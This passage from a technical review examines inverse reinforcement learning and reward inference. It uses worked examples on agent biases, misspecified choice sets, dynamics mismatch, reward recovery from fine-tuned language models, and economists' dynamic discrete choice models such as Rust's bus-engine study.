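Suppose an agent stands three steps from a reward of 1 and six steps from a reward of 4, and plans only four steps ahead. The distant reward has no effect on its plan, so it goes to the near one. An observer knows the near reward but thinks the distant one could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. If she knows the agent plans only four steps ahead, she learns nothing about the distant reward and her log loss stays at 1.61. If she assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$ and no discounting, she concludes the distant reward is almost certainly 0 or 1. She then gives the true value a probability of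 about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, which is a log loss of 30.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but watching the agent also leads the observer to a worse decision. Her initial beliefs gave the distant reward an average value of 2, so without watching she would have planned a route to it and earned 4. After watching, she plans a route to the near reward and earns 1.

The observer's model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who treated a limited horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did better. In the example above, the observer would draw the right conclusion if she assumed a horizon of three, four or five steps, because none of these reaches the distant reward. All these tests used exact planners, whereas the neural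 network of Shah and colleagues lost much of the benefit of modelling a bias because it planned imprecisely.

### Mistakes about the options a person had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

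The harm from such a mistake depends on which options the observer adds or leaves out. Suppose the lift is worth 3 to a commuter, the stairs 2 and the ramp 0, but she is new to the building and hasn't noticed the lift. She takes the stairs. An observer who thinks she knew about all three options wrongly infers that she prefers the stairs to the lift, but correctly infers that she prefers the stairs to the ramp. An observer who thinks she was choosing between just the lift and the stairs makes the same wrong inference and learns nothing about the ramp.

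Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of mistake, with 24 randomly generated cases in each, in four 20-by-20 grids that contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she was aware of. The observer knew the reward at the goal and had to infer how much she minded lava and each extra step. Regret here is the true reward lost relative to knowing the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

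| The observer's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the mistake usually didn't change the observer's plan. The means in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping her real set with the observer's assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. When both versions are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. In the second row, the observer wrongly assumes that the person rejected options she never considered, but still draws true conclusions because the option she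 took was the best.

The last class is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the observer considers. In one case, the person knew only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer considered other routes, all shorter and with less lava, and inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava. The worst case in this class had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for all 24 cases.

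Freedman and colleagues drew these sets of options at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried a more natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The regret was 0.666. They suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options, but the observer in this example did that. If the person does something the observer thought impossible, the observer can tell immediately that the assumed set of options is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on some safe behaviour.

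### Demonstrations from an environment with different dynamics

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study a learner whose environment differs from the demonstrator's. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a person who drives a different model of car. The learner sees how often the demonstrator visits each state, and looks for a maximum causal entropy policy that visits each state just as often in its own environment. The reward depends only on the state.

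Let $\pi_1$ be the policy the learner would have found if the demonstrator had acted in the learner's environment, and $\pi_2$ the policy it finds from the mismatched demonstrations. Viano and colleagues prove that in the learner's environment

$$\lvert J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \rvert \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(\tau_L, \tau_E)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $d$ is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any action.

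They illustrate the loss with a three-state example. From the start state, the first action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second leads to a bad state, which gives −1. In the demonstrator's environment, the first action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state, while in the learner's environment it never fails. The demonstrator always chooses the first action, so it reaches the good state 90% of the time. To match this frequency, the learner chooses the second action 10% of the time, which lowers its expected discounted return by 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

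The theorem allows a loss of 18 here, the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch. But the bound is ten times too large at this discount factor. The inferred reward still favours the good state, so a program that maximised it would lose nothing. The learner would infer the wrong reward only with a larger mismatch. If the first action failed 60% of the time, the demonstrator would still choose it but would mostly end up in the bad state, and the learner would infer that the bad state was the goal.

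Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time causes all the visits to the bad state that the learner has to match, so the learner can choose the good state whenever it is in control. When the learner later acts without the opponent, it loses no reward.

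In five kinds of grid, Viano and colleagues varied the share of random moves from 0 to 20% in the demonstrator's environment and from 0 to 10% in the learner's. The standard method's performance declined as the mismatch grew, while the robust method often stayed close to the best possible. When the demonstrator's environment had little randomness, the robust method could do slightly worse because it was too cautious. The main comparison used the opponent strength that had worked best. In practice, the learner would have to choose the strength by estimating the mismatch, and if the opponent is too weak, the robust method's performance declines steadily, as the standard method's does.

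### Recovering the training reward of a language model

Since 2024, researchers have run similar experiments on language models. Developers often train these models to write answers that score well under a reward model, a separate program that rates text. An experimenter who chooses the reward model knows the true reward and can try to recover it from the trained language model's answers.

This kind of training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. If the training succeeds completely, the reward of answer $o$ to prompt $x$ satisfies

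$$R(x,o) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(o \mid x)}{\pi_0(o \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so comparing the two models can't reveal it. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt is potential shaping in a task with a single step.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used this relationship to recover five known reward models from versions of Llama-2-7B trained on them. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contained answers by the original model, and used the network's score as the inferred reward. This score had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward and agreed with it on 84% to 88% of pairs of answers. They then trained the original model on the inferred reward. In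 one comparison, this achieved about 94% of the original training's gain in true reward but closed only about half of the statistical distance between the original and trained models' answers. They acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but they don't measure how many.

In an earlier experiment, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The rewards inferred from these models classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. This was slightly better than the true reward model's accuracy, so the figure measures how well the inferred rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the training reward. A single run of the smaller model produced 60 successive versions of the inferred reward. Eight of them classified text about equally well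 but differed in how strongly they rewarded harmless text and punished toxic text. These eight examples from one run give some idea of how much fitting rewards can vary, but they don't show how large the whole set is.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated the size of that set. They described the reward as a weighted sum of text features and calculated an approximate probability distribution over the weights, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. The spread of the distribution measures the remaining ambiguity. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they fitted the weights either in a single round or in five rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. The logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows, was −196 after the single round and −897 after five.

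This difference is so large because it adds up over all the weights. With 2,048 weights, the usual number of features for a model of this size, each weight's standard deviation would be only about 16% smaller on average. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same result however one divided the data into rounds. If both procedures used the same data, the difference must therefore come from the approximation, which treats the weights as independent and so tends to understate the ambiguity.

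The remaining ambiguity still affected training. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward inferred after the first of the five rounds, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off or lost the topic. Rewards from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without this problem. The first reward looked adequate for judging existing answers, but training pushed the model towards answers unlike any the observer had seen.

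In all three experiments, the experimenters trained the agent with a known reward, and the observer compared its answers from before and after training. The experiments therefore test whether one can recover a reward when the link from reward to behaviour is roughly as assumed. They provide little evidence about language models whose behaviour comes from many sources, or about people.

### Observed errors and the worst cases

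The experiments on biases, options and dynamics date from 2020 and 2021, before Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to the opposite reward. In the experiments, small errors mostly did little harm. Losses grew gradually with the mismatch in Viano and colleagues' experiments, and most of the mistakes that Freedman and colleagues tested had no effect. Later tests gave similar results, including those by Hong and colleagues in 2022 on grids and a landing game, and by Petriconi and colleagues in 2026 on simulated bandit learners.

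One reason is that the observer had far less to infer in these experiments than in the theorems. Chan and colleagues' random problems had three unknown numbers, and Freedman and colleagues' grids had two unknown weights. Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out successor redistribution. These restrictions keep the observer from returning the rewards with large cancelling entries that the worst-case proofs use.

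Large errors also occurred without any such construction. The observer drew confident but wrong conclusions when the agent was short-sighted or failed to notice an option, both of which are ordinary human failings. In both cases, the mistake in the observer's model was large enough to change which option the agent seemed to prefer. Limiting the range of possible rewards does not prevent this, because the wrong reward is one of the simple candidates.

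The simulations can't show how often people make mistakes of this size. Each of Chan and colleagues' agents had a single bias and applied it the same way in every state, while people have several biases at once, possibly including some that psychologists haven't discovered. Their finding that irrational behaviour can be more informative also requires an accurate model of the bias. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they didn't try this with people. All eight of their agents also plan, though with a distorted formula, so none behaves like a commuter who takes the lift out of habit and may not be planning at all.

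## Evidence from human choices

Real people's choices reflect habits, false beliefs and impatience all at once, but nobody knows the reward behind them. Economists have studied this version of the problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". They infer rewards, which they call payoffs, mainly to predict how people will respond to an untried policy.

Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the old tax, then simulated the market under other taxes. In these simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

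### A decision about bus engines

John Rust, the review's second author, published the classic study in 1987. It concerns Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and regularly decided whether to keep or replace a bus's engine. Rust modelled this as a decision process in which the state is the mileage since the last replacement, the actions are keeping and replacing the engine, and the payoffs are negated costs. He estimated the replacement cost Zurcher perceived and how running costs rise with mileage.

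If Zurcher were a perfect optimiser who looked only at mileage, he would treat any two buses with the same mileage alike, and a single exception would refute the model. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw things missing from the data, such as an odd noise from the engine. These are the source of the hidden terms in a dynamic discrete choice model. If the hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time, his choices at mileage $x$ satisfy

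$$\log \frac{P(\text{replace} \mid x)}{P(\text{keep} \mid x)} = \frac{Q(x,\text{replace}) - Q(x,\text{keep})}{\sigma}$$

Here $Q$ is the soft Q-function and $\sigma$ is the scale of the hidden terms. Kang proved that this model is equivalent to the maximum causal entropy model with $\sigma$ in place of $\alpha$. The formula determines costs only in units of $\sigma$, so converting them into dollars requires an outside figure, such as the price of an engine.

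Rust's estimation method uses two nested loops. The inner loop computes how often Zurcher would replace an engine at each mileage, given a guess at the costs. The outer loop adjusts the guess to make his recorded decisions as probable as possible. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions about the hidden terms restrictive and say economists make them to keep the computation manageable. A bus with a lasting defect, for example, would violate independence, because the same hidden loss would return every month.

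### What the choices leave open

A simplified version of the problem shows how little the replacement rate reveals by itself. Suppose an engine counts as new for one year and as worn after that, and the owner can replace only worn engines. A new engine costs nothing to run, a worn one costs 1 a year, and a replacement costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\sigma = 1$, the owner replaces a worn engine 37% of the time, which is exactly the rate that each row of the table predicts.

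| Discount factor | What the owner believes about a new engine | Yearly cost of a worn engine | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It becomes worn after one year | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | It becomes worn after one year | 1 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | Each year it has an even chance of staying new | 1 | 2.39 |
| 0.9 | It becomes worn after one year | 0 | 0.10 |

Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that, in general, choices alone do not determine payoffs, discount factor and beliefs together. In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy's 40 independent numbers would have to determine 50 payoffs, the discount factor and 450 probabilities for the person's beliefs.

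Economists fill the gap with assumptions. The most common one about beliefs is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the beliefs from what happened to the buses. Researchers often assume a value for the discount factor too, but Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that a researcher can infer it from choices if people have rational expectations and she knows enough about the payoffs. Suppose running costs are the same at two mileages, but one is closer to the point where repairs become expensive. If Zurcher replaces engines more often at that mileage, he is looking ahead, and the size of the difference depends on how much he discounts the future.

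Even with the discount factor and the beliefs fixed, the payoffs remain ambiguous. The first and last rows of the table show this with two sets of costs that differ by potential shaping. Rust's model limits the ambiguity by using a cost formula with only a few unknown parameters, which helps only if the formula is right.

### Fixing one payoff in every state

The other standard remedy is normalisation, in which the researcher fixes the payoff of one action in every state, usually at zero. The choices then determine the payoffs of all other actions, because potential shaping has one free number per state and normalisation supplies one condition per state. The assumption is most plausible when the action means doing nothing or leaving. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets a payoff of zero from then on. The last row of the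 table instead sets the cost of running a worn engine to zero, although the true cost is not zero.

Newer methods allow other conditions. GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, fixes the average payoff in each state under some reference policy $\mu$:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

The researcher chooses both $\mu$ and $g$. If $\mu$ always takes the same action, this is the usual normalisation. In medicine, $\mu$ could be standard care, with $g$ estimated from historical records of how patients fared under it. The payoffs are then

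$$r(s,a) = g(s) + Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

where $Q$ is the ordinary Q-function of the policy $\mu$ for the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$.

In the engine example, suppose $\mu$ always keeps the engine and $g$ is zero. The logarithms of the owner's choice probabilities are −0.467 for keeping a worn engine and −0.987 for replacing it. Keeping the engine forever is worth $-0.467/(1-0.9) = -4.67$, and replacing it once and then keeping the new one forever is worth −4.77. The difference gives a replacement cost of 0.10, as in the last row of the table. If the researcher knows from the company's accounts that a worn engine costs 1 a year and sets $g$ to −1 for a worn engine, the same calculation gives the true cost of 2.

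The first step, estimating the choice probabilities, is classification, and the second can use regression. In experiments, GenPQR was more stable than an earlier method when people rarely took the reference action or had many actions to choose from. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) adds confidence intervals for quantities computed from such payoffs, without requiring a formula for the payoffs. The intervals account for sampling error but not for error from a wrong normalisation.

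### When the normalisation changes the prediction

A prediction can be correct even when the normalisation is wrong. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) examined which predictions about new policies depend on the normalisation. They found, according to Rawat and Rust, that predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to such assumptions, but important classes of predictions are not. The engine example includes predictions of both kinds. The table compares the replacement rates predicted from the true costs (1 for running a worn engine and 2 for a replacement) with those predicted from the normalised costs (0 and 0.10).

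| Change | Prediction from true costs | Prediction from normalised costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| The city pays a grant of 0.5 for each replacement | 46% | 46% |
| The cost of a replacement falls by half | 55% | 38% |
| New engines now have an even chance of staying new each year | 43% | 32% |

A replacement saves 1 in running costs this year and 1 next year, which is worth 1.9 after discounting. The normalised replacement cost is the true cost of 2 minus this saving, or 0.10. A grant of known size raises the payoff of replacing by the same amount under both sets of costs, so the predictions agree. But halving the replacement cost saves the owner 1 under the true costs and only 0.05 under the normalised ones.

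The true and normalised costs even give opposite predictions for more durable engines. Under the true costs, a more durable engine saves more on running costs, so replacing becomes more attractive. Under the normalised costs, the saving stays at 1.9 however long the engine lasts. Greater durability then only delays the owner's next chance to benefit from a favourable hidden term, so the predicted replacement rate falls. This is another example of the earlier result that a learned reward can fail when the transition dynamics change.

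Comparing policies in the original environment requires no normalisation. Ignoring the hidden terms, keeping a worn engine for ever is worth −10 under the true costs, and replacing every worn engine is worth −10.53. The normalised costs give 0 and −0.53, so the difference is the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all rewards that fit the choices give the same differences in value between policies. These rewards also give the same predictions of how the person would behave if some options disappeared, as when a hospital removes a treatment from its menu, and of how much she would gain or lose. As before, the transition dynamics and the discount factor must stay the same.

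To predict when owners will scrap their buses, if they couldn't do so before, the researcher needs to know the level of the payoffs, which requires real information about the cost of running the buses. An owner who expects to lose 10 from running an old bus would pay to get rid of it, while one who expects to lose nothing would not.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

The assumption of rational expectations can also be false. If the engine owner overestimates how long new engines last, as in the third row of the first table, his true replacement cost is 2.39. A researcher who assumes his beliefs are correct infers a cost of 2 from the same behaviour.

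Researchers can estimate beliefs from choices when they have good reason to treat the payoffs as known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that does this for professional tennis players. The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. Anderson and colleagues assume that the server gets a payoff of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they estimate the server's beliefs about how each direction affects the chance of winning. They restrict the form of these beliefs so that the choices can determine them. They found that the servers did not play optimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs. Professional players have long experience and strong incentives, so the assumption of rational expectations may be even less safe for the everyday decisions that economists usually study.

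The conclusion that the players' beliefs are wrong depends on the assumed payoffs. Suppose a server wins 66% of points when he serves wide and 62% when he serves down the middle, yet mostly serves down the middle. He must misjudge his chances if he cares only about winning, but his beliefs may be correct if he also wants to spare a sore shoulder. Professional sport is an unusually favourable case for inferring beliefs from choices, because it is easier to defend the assumption that players want to win than most assumptions about preferences.

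Mu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about people in laboratory experiments. They attribute the participants' poor choices to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Rawat and Rust note that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether their poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from wrong beliefs.

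### Testing an inferred reward without knowing the true one

Researchers have no true reward to compare against, so they check whether the inferred reward predicts new choices, predicts how people respond to a changed environment, or agrees with some other measure of what people want.

Inferred rewards have predicted new choices well. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied a maximum entropy method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust is a 2024 Google Maps study, which inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips. Its model had 360 million parameters and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

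But we can't use accurate prediction in a familiar environment to choose between rewards that fit equally well, such as the two sets of engine costs. Predictions can also be accurate when the inferred preferences are wrong. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, if someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model in which he wants to smoke will predict his behaviour well.

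Predicting the response to a change is a harder test. Todd and Wolpin (2006) studied an experiment in Mexico that gave some families subsidies for sending their children to school. They estimated a model of schooling and fertility from the families without subsidies and used it to predict how the subsidies would change behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that the predictions were accurate, and that the same kind of test succeeded in Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction. In that study's model, the state included the text of each chapter, and readers weighed the cost of the next episode against the pleasure of continuing the story. Lee and colleagues also used the estimated payoffs to compare pricing schemes, and concluded that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

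These successes support using the models to predict responses of the kind tested, but they are weaker evidence that the payoffs are the true ones. A school subsidy is like the grant for new engines, whose effect both sets of costs predict equally well. If the model's value of money is right, it can predict a subsidy's effect even when its normalisation is wrong. A better test of the payoffs would be a change in the transition dynamics, such as a new school that makes children more likely to pass their exams.

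### Temptation, false beliefs and human judges

Evans and colleagues compared an algorithm's inferences with people's judgements. Their model describes an agent by her preferences, her beliefs, how noisily she chooses, how steeply she discounts, and whether she foresees her changes of mind. It allows hyperbolic discounting and computes the probability of each combination of these features, given what the agent did.

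The tests used simple maps of a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One character, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she stops there. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, since the other branch was closer to her starting point. Under the model, she either chooses very noisily or is a naïve hyperbolic discounter. In the second case, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist temptation.

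Another character, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting shop, which suggests that she is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. But if the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she might instead have been heading there for noodles.

Modelling temptation can reverse the inferred preference. In one example, the agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the visit to the café was noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café, but this rises if the observer starts out more confident that the agent doesn't choose at random.

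In the first experiment with human judges, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's and rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the character had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to the explanations that the character wanted variety, liked long walks or preferred doughnuts. In later experiments with less information, people offered a wider range of explanations, and Evans and colleagues report that their model could predict which ones people found plausible.

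The agreement shows that the model interprets behaviour much as people do. It can't show that either interpretation is correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to check. The judges in the first experiment had also seen evidence that the character preferred the café before they explained the visit to the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. That may well be true, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that such judgements rest on shared assumptions about what counts as a lapse. A model that matches the judges has the same assumptions built in, including any that are wrong.

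### Human and artificial demonstrations

For some physical tasks, the experimenter can at least measure success. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks. In eight, the demonstrator was an artificial agent trained on the task's reward. In the other two, a person operated a simulated robot hand to open a door or hammer in a nail. The learner saw 11 demonstrations of each task, and the experimenters scored its performance by the task's own reward.

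In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner earns a reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's. Orsini and colleagues compared several formulas for this reward, including

$$\log D - \log(1-D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log(1-D)$$

When the discriminator estimates a 20% chance that a step came from the demonstrator, the first formula gives a penalty of 1.39, while the second gives a small reward of 0.22. With safeguards against favouring longer or shorter attempts, the first formula worked best for artificial demonstrators and the second for human ones.

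Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data, and that a method tested only on artificial ones may do badly with people. This weakens the case for relying on simulations like those in the previous section, although only two of the study's ten tasks used human data. The study also measured the learner's performance on the task, not whether it had inferred what the operator wanted. A person who opens a door with a simulated hand may also care about comfort or about finishing quickly. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with human players of a landing game, the reward error fell as the model of the players improved, which is more encouraging.

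For the door task with human data, ignoring the operator's actions and comparing only the states they led to worked better. The standard behavioural models infer rewards from how often a person takes each action, but the action data didn't help here.
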